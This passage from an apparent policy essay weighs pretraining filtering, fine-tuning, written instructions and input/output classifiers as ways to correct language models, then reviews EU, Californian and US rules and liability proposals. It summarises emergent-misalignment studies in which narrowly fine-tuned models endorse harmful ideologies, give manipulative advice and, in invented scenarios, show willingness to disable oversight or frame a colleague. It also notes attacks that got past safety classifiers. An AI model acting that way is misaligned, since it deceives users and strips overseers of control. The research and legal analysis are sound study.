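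How much these results support Ohm depends on the method. Activation steering gained the most from the 4chan data, but it belongs to none of his four stages. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, is fine-tuning in his sense, and its score dropped by 11 points. Supervised fine-tuning gained less than 2 points. The fine-tuning data were general collections of instructions and preferences, so a set written specifically against toxicity might have done better.

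The row for the written instruction deserves more attention than it would get under Ohm's scheme. Two sentences asking for respectful output lowered the clean model's score more than either kind of fine-tuning did, but on a second set of prompts the same instruction made almost no difference to that model.

### Knowledge left out of pretraining

The clearest evidence against a general preference for fine-tuning comes from research on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed text related to biological threats. Software flagged every document containing at least two terms from a long list. In one version, a small classifier also reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored harmless ones. The classifier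 used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

The researchers tested the models with exam questions on biology relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. When the filtered models had to assess each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. On other subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Filtering still hindered their learning after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining did.

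*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, notes that further fine-tuning can weaken safety training. One explanation it gives is that safety fine-tuning suppresses a capability without removing it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also describes capabilities as extremely hard to remove once a base model has them. Ohm valued fine-tuning over filters because changes to the weights travel with the model, but if fine-tuning only suppressed a capability, that capability travels with the model too. This matters most for open-weight models, whose users can train them further.

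Ohm doubted that anyone could search a pretraining corpus well, and his doubt is still partly justified. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* used only the list of terms, and it removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents, about the same share as the Shutterstock list had removed from C4. Standard tests of general ability showed no harm, but they would hardly detect the loss of a dialect or of writing about a minority, which was the damage Dodge and colleagues found in C4. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may change a model in ways the tests miss. One remedy is to filter tokens instead of whole documents, so a developer can remove a dangerous passage and keep the rest of the article.

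Removing biology text worked, and so did adding 4chan text, an apparent conflict that O'Brien and colleagues discuss. They examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found no consistent gain in resistance to retraining. They guess that precise technical knowledge comes from a few documents, so a model not trained on them cannot reconstruct it. Rudeness, or willingness to help with a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. For tendencies like these, the model may even need bad examples to recognise what it should avoid.

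This conjecture is plausible, but it rests on models much smaller than commercial ones. It also does not rule out pretraining's influence on tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) also trained models of 6.9 billion weights, but varied the amount of training text about AI behaviour. Extra synthetic documents about AI behaving badly made the models noticeably worse. Extra documents about AI behaving well cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened the effect but did not erase it.

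Ohm considered adding text in pretraining as a remedy for a political slant, but not for rudeness. Tice and colleagues show that added text can also change a model's behavior more generally. Adding text is less promising as a way to suppress knowledge. When O'Brien's team mixed deliberately false biology texts into the training data, they gave no clear benefit beyond filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

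Ohm recommended that lawmakers take a hands-off approach to pretraining, but developers do intervene at that stage. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, most leading AI companies now filter their data for safety, at least in a basic way. However, O'Brien's team found in 2025 that the companies that mentioned such filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result, which left outsiders little basis for relying on it.

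### Narrow training with broad effects

Ohm warned that fine-tuning can have unpredictable side effects. Researchers have since found one they call emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples worsens its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In the original experiment, the examples were computer code with security flaws. The resulting model sometimes endorsed harmful ideologies or gave manipulative advice when users asked questions unrelated to code.

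Other teams have reproduced the effect with different data and training methods. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found it after training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on harmless data, a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences. They combined four measures of misalignment, including the model's truthfulness and its willingness, in invented scenarios, to disable oversight or frame a colleague. Average misalignment rose from 0.03 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

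This experiment supports Ohm's advice to test and repair in cycles. The researchers gave the damaged model a second round of fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless examples. Correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge questions and an exercise in recognising its own writing each brought the average down to between 0.05 and 0.08. The repair was less complete in one of the two other models they tested.

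Damage from harmful training proved harder to prevent than to repair. Training Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, on sound financial advice beforehand worsened the damage from later training on risky financial advice.

Developers have to notice the damage from fine-tuning before they can correct it, and a narrow test may miss it. Tagade and colleagues asked each of their fine-tuned models "Who are you?" a hundred times. Many gave dozens of conflicting answers, which the researchers take as a sign that the training had unsettled the model's usual character. But the GPT-4.1 model they had trained on insecure code still answered almost normally. Its answers became unstable only when they told it to format its reply as Python code.

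If a judge ordered a company to correct one false statement and the company chose to fine-tune, it would have to check that the statement was gone and also test the model on unrelated subjects and in unusual formats. These experiments undermine Ohm's picture of fine-tuning as the narrow end of a funnel, but none of them started with a small set of accurate corrections, so they do not show that an ordinary repair of that kind would cause such damage.

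### Filters around the model

A model trained without certain knowledge can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered the biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A product that searches the web could therefore give the model information that its developer had filtered out of the training data.

Input and output filters can help with this because they inspect the text, wherever it came from. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that classifiers reading both prompts and answers had cut the success rate of simulated attacks on a Claude model from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by less than half a percentage point, but raised the cost of running the model by almost a quarter. In a public challenge soon afterwards, a few of the several hundred participants still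 got past them.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier work that input classifiers can make attacks much less likely to succeed but are unlikely to stop them all. Ohm's remark that a filter can be demonstrably foolproof holds for a program that blocks a name, but not for a classifier that has to distinguish a student's question about viruses from a terrorist's.

A company that keeps its weights private can also combine the two approaches. O'Brien's team suggests that it could leave sensitive biology out of pretraining, store it in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only for trusted users. The same model would then give a vaccine researcher an answer that it would not give an anonymous user.

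### Which stage for which goal

The experiments suggest that when to correct a model depends less on the breadth of the goal, which is how Ohm sorts goals, than on whether the developer wants the model to lack certain information or to behave differently with the information it has. Removing knowledge about biological threats before pretraining has lasted longer than suppressing it later, even though the subject is narrow. And 80 well-written answers moved GPT-3 a good way towards general courtesy and respect, which are broad goals.

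Fine-tuning has worked best for changing a model's manner and attitude, including most of what Ohm means by bias, although the gains in small models have sometimes been slight and pretraining can give fine-tuning a better start. Pretraining has worked best for keeping specialised knowledge out of weights that other people may later retrain. Filters are most useful against misuse of a product that its maker hosts, especially when the dangerous text comes from users or search tools. A written instruction is worth trying first to change tone, since it costs almost nothing and a company can withdraw it the same day if it fails.

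## How readers and lawmakers have treated fine-tuning

Few people have responded to Ohm's essay in print. The clearest evidence of how it was received is a December 2024 podcast from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, in which Ohm talked with the legal scholar Filippo Lancieri. Lancieri had already given feedback on the essay, in which Ohm thanks him and the participants in an ETH workshop.

Other scholars have asked where law should intervene, mostly without addressing Ohm's answer. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) make a competing proposal in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, which cites two of Ohm's older articles but not "Focusing on Fine-Tuning".

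### What engineers wanted lawyers to understand

*Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a technical assessment of how well lawyers understand the two training stages, and it predates Ohm's essay. It describes a two-day meeting of computer scientists and lawyers in Honolulu in July 2023. Ohm took part and is one of the report's many listed authors, though they did not all endorse every claim in it.

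The technical participants used "pre-training" to mean the first, general phase of training, while the legal scholars assumed it meant preparing the data before any training began. A lawyer who made that mistake would read a rule about pre-training as a rule about collecting and cleaning data. Cooper and colleagues add that legal experts shared some misconceptions about what each stage does. They want machine learning researchers to stress how much pre-training influences a model's capabilities.

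Ohm's essay clarifies the vocabulary, but his advice to be hands-off about pretraining conflicts with the workshop's warning. The conflict is limited, because the warning was about what models can do, while most of Ohm's examples are about how they behave. But when a capability is itself dangerous, as with knowledge of biological weapons, the engineers' emphasis is the better guide.

Cooper and colleagues also doubt that the distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning is very meaningful. They write that both are "just training" and that the division reflects how developers happen to organise their work. One company may release a model, a second may fine-tune it, and a third may fine-tune the result. They consider it a matter of semantics whether the third company started from a pretrained or a fine-tuned model. The label would matter a great deal under a statute that regulated only one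 of the stages, since companies would have a reason to describe their work as the other.

### Other places to intervene

The proposal closest to Ohm's, an article in the writer Brian Chau's newsletter From the New World, goes further than he does by recommending fine-tuning as "the single point of intervention for all executive agencies". The article is undated, but it probably came out after Ohm's essay because it mentions Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. It cites low cost and precision, as Ohm does, and also argues that fine-tuning happens late enough that a rule about it would not disturb earlier research.

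As evidence, the article cites the researcher David Rozado, who spent less than $300 on computing to change ChatGPT's political preferences. This contradicts Ohm's suggestion that a political slant might need correcting in pretraining. But the article goes too far when it concludes that slanted training data has little effect or is trivial to correct because politically neutral models exist. A model can give balanced answers to a political questionnaire and still know far more about one country's politics than another's.

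The low price of fine-tuning also weakens the proposal. If giving a model new political preferences costs $300, anyone with the weights or access to a fine-tuning service can change them back for about the same amount. A single point of intervention for every agency would also leave out the complaints that Ohm himself excluded, such as claims that a company had no right to train on certain works.

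In a paper first circulated as *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and colleagues say they would rather lawmakers not regulate models by their technical features. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and each use raises different concerns. A rule for the whole model can't account for those differences, so lawmakers rely on things that are easy to measure, such as the amount of computation used in training. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules broad in scope but shallow in substance.

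They also expect companies to work around technical rules, and cite European legislation on genetically modified crops as an example. The legislation covered plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with similar commercial traits. It did not cover these methods, although they may be no safer. A law about fine-tuning would invite the same response, because a company could change a model's behaviour with a system prompt, a retrieval system or activation steering and truthfully say that it had not fine-tuned anything.

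Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort, under three conditions. Regulating uses and effects must be demonstrably impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the harms. One candidate is a rule requiring image generators to have filters against sexual images of real people made without their consent. The harm is immediate and easy to inflict at scale, and punishing people afterwards does not undo it. Filtering is the stage that Ohm mostly set aside, and Wang and colleagues concede that people have so far found ways around such filters.

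*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, sorts interventions by the actor they target, from upstream to downstream: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, the platforms that support them, and users. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that interventions become blunter as their targets move further upstream.

This resembles Ohm's funnel, but the two schemes group the stages differently. Curl and Rozenshtein count model developers as downstream, so a developer's pretraining and fine-tuning both fall there. Their examples of upstream targets are chips, cloud computing and data. They also give a different reason why upstream regulation is blunt. Ohm worries about side effects inside the model, while Curl and Rozenshtein are concerned with how much an actor knows about the use. A chip maker cannot tell whether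 its product will help write a phishing email or an advertisement, but the company that runs the application often can.

Their argument exposes a weakness in fine-tuning that Ohm does not discuss. A developer who trains a model to refuse virology questions does so before knowing who will ask, so the refusal also applies to vaccine researchers unless someone builds in an exception. A deployer that checks its customers' identities can treat these researchers differently, although Curl and Rozenshtein warn that monitoring is hard at scale and that some deployers lack the money or incentive to do it.

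### Laws that count computation

Many lawmakers have used the scale of training to decide which models to regulate. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) criticises this choice, arguing that nearly every major regulation in force or in draft assumes that AI improves mainly through pretraining with ever more data and computation, which regulators can track. The "pretraining frontier" is the limit that current resources place on that method. If companies reach it and find other ways to make models more capable, the rules will lose their effect just as the risks from the new methods grow.

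*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model at narrow tasks but usually adds little general capability. Its examples are two families of models tuned to follow instructions and one trained further on mathematics. In each, fine-tuning took less than 10 per cent as much computation as the original training.

Those examples date from 2022, before developers such as xAI scaled up reinforcement learning. A threshold that counted only the first training run would now miss much of a current model's training. Counting all training together avoids that problem, but it only determines whose models the law covers. It doesn't address Ohm's question of at which stage to correct a model.

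### When a European fine-tuner becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

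A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become a provider too, with a provider's legal duties. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, two weeks before these duties began to apply. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuning will reach this threshold only in exceptional cases.

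The threshold is high. For GPT-3, it would be a third of the 3.14 × 10²³ operations used in training, or about 1.05 × 10²³. Training a network takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, needs about 1.05 × 10¹² operations per token. A modifier could therefore train it on almost 100 billion more tokens before becoming a provider. Training three times on Ohm's hypothetical dataset of a million tokens would use about one 33,000th of that amount. At the price Ohm quoted for GPT-3.5, reaching the threshold would have cost about $800,000.

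Modifiers often cannot find out how much computation the original developer used. In that case, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Customers of a developer that keeps its figures secret can therefore face a stricter rule. For GPT-3, the fallback would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations, less than a third of the threshold based on the computation actually used, and a modifier would reach it after training on about 32 billion tokens.

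Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that any further training by the original developer, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The developer's existing duties therefore continue. A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its own modification, so it does not have to document the original pretraining run. This answers part of the worry that regulating fine-tuning would burden small companies with responsibility for other people's models.

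These rules assign responsibility to whoever has done a large amount of fine-tuning, but none of them requires a provider to correct a model that way. A provider that has to reduce a systemic risk can choose the stage at which to do it. Anyone whose modification falls below the threshold has none of a provider's duties under this part of the Act.

The one-third threshold is weak because computation is a poor measure of harm. The fine-tuning runs that caused emergent misalignment used far less than a third of the original computation. Another part of the Act covers some of this gap with rules based on use. A company that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, can become the provider of a high-risk system however little training it did. This approach is closer to what Wang and colleagues recommend.

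### Liability for a modified model

Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025) proposes keeping a compute threshold but adding a second test, which they call consequence scanning. This test determines whether a modification introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. They structure it using failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection.

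Their examples show why computation alone is not enough. In one, a company fine-tunes a model on documents that happen to include several news reports of misconduct at an organisation, and the model then falsely accuses a law professor who works there. In another, an assistant for maintenance workers retrieves an outdated manual and puts them in danger. The second case involves no training, so it would fall below even the lowest compute threshold.

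The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so its manufacturer can be liable for defects. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as a manufacturer, and that the same modification should make a company a provider under the AI Act. They would give small companies simpler compliance procedures but no relief from liability.

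Hacker and Holweg suggest finding out who caused a harm by keeping a copy of the base model and running the same tests on both versions. If the problem appears only in the modified version, it is reasonable to blame the modifier. This would work well in the law professor's case. Wang and colleagues are less hopeful about separating the contributions. American product liability law has a doctrine for makers of components, but it assumes that the component remains distinct inside the finished product. A base model can't be separated from the fine-tuning done to it, so they expect courts to need long and expensive inquiries into what each company changed.

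The comparison could also lead a court to blame the wrong company. If harmless fine-tuning weakened the original developer's safety training, the original model would pass the test and the modified one would fail, even though the original developer had left the dangerous capability in the model. A court would need to ask what that developer knew about the weakness and whether it had warned its customers. Hacker and Holweg allow for liability where a developer failed to warn about known limitations.

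Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects that the law still treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what the model does and the risks it poses, and argues that liability should therefore follow control over those capabilities. Zhang proposes a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process and separate liability for the data. Modifiers would have to disclose risks, keep records, and be liable for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable. Zhang thinks the European Union has begun to move in this direction, while China's rules on generative AI provide a basis for doing so but no specific way of assigning responsibility.

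The foreseeability standard would probably cause the most argument. Researchers have published so many examples of unexpected damage from fine-tuning that a court could find the general danger foreseeable even if the particular failure was not. That would weaken a defence based on Ohm's claim that nobody can anticipate the side effects, which might otherwise seem complete. The modifier would then have a duty to test the model on subjects outside its training data. Records of the fine-tuning run would also help, since a court cannot reconstruct it from the weights alone.

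Curl and Rozenshtein start from an older principle of tort law, which places liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. They concede that this party can be hard to identify. If a user relies on false medical information from a chatbot, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, a platform could have labelled the text, and the user could have checked it.

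### American rules

The US federal government has touched on Ohm's subject in its rules for buying language models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and in December the Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on writing this requirement into contracts. The memorandum allows agencies to ask vendors about pretraining, post-training and system prompts. Under the order, a vendor can disclose its ideological judgments through its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. A vendor could use fine-tuning to make its model neutral, but the government does not require it.

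California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, includes fine-tuning in the computing threshold that determines which developers it regulates. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore cross the threshold, although neither run would alone. This rule partly answers Caputo's objection.

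Under California's law, a small company that fine-tunes such a model does not become a frontier developer, because it has not used that much computation itself. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents. As in Europe, companies decide how to correct their models.

In 2026 the federal government went further and intervened in model releases. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a nominally voluntary arrangement that gives officials access to leading models before their public release. In June the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. These controls apply to finished models, whatever mix of pretraining and fine-tuning produced them.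 The forced withdrawal resembled the product recalls that Ohm preferred to licensing, although the government used its power over exports rather than a product safety law.
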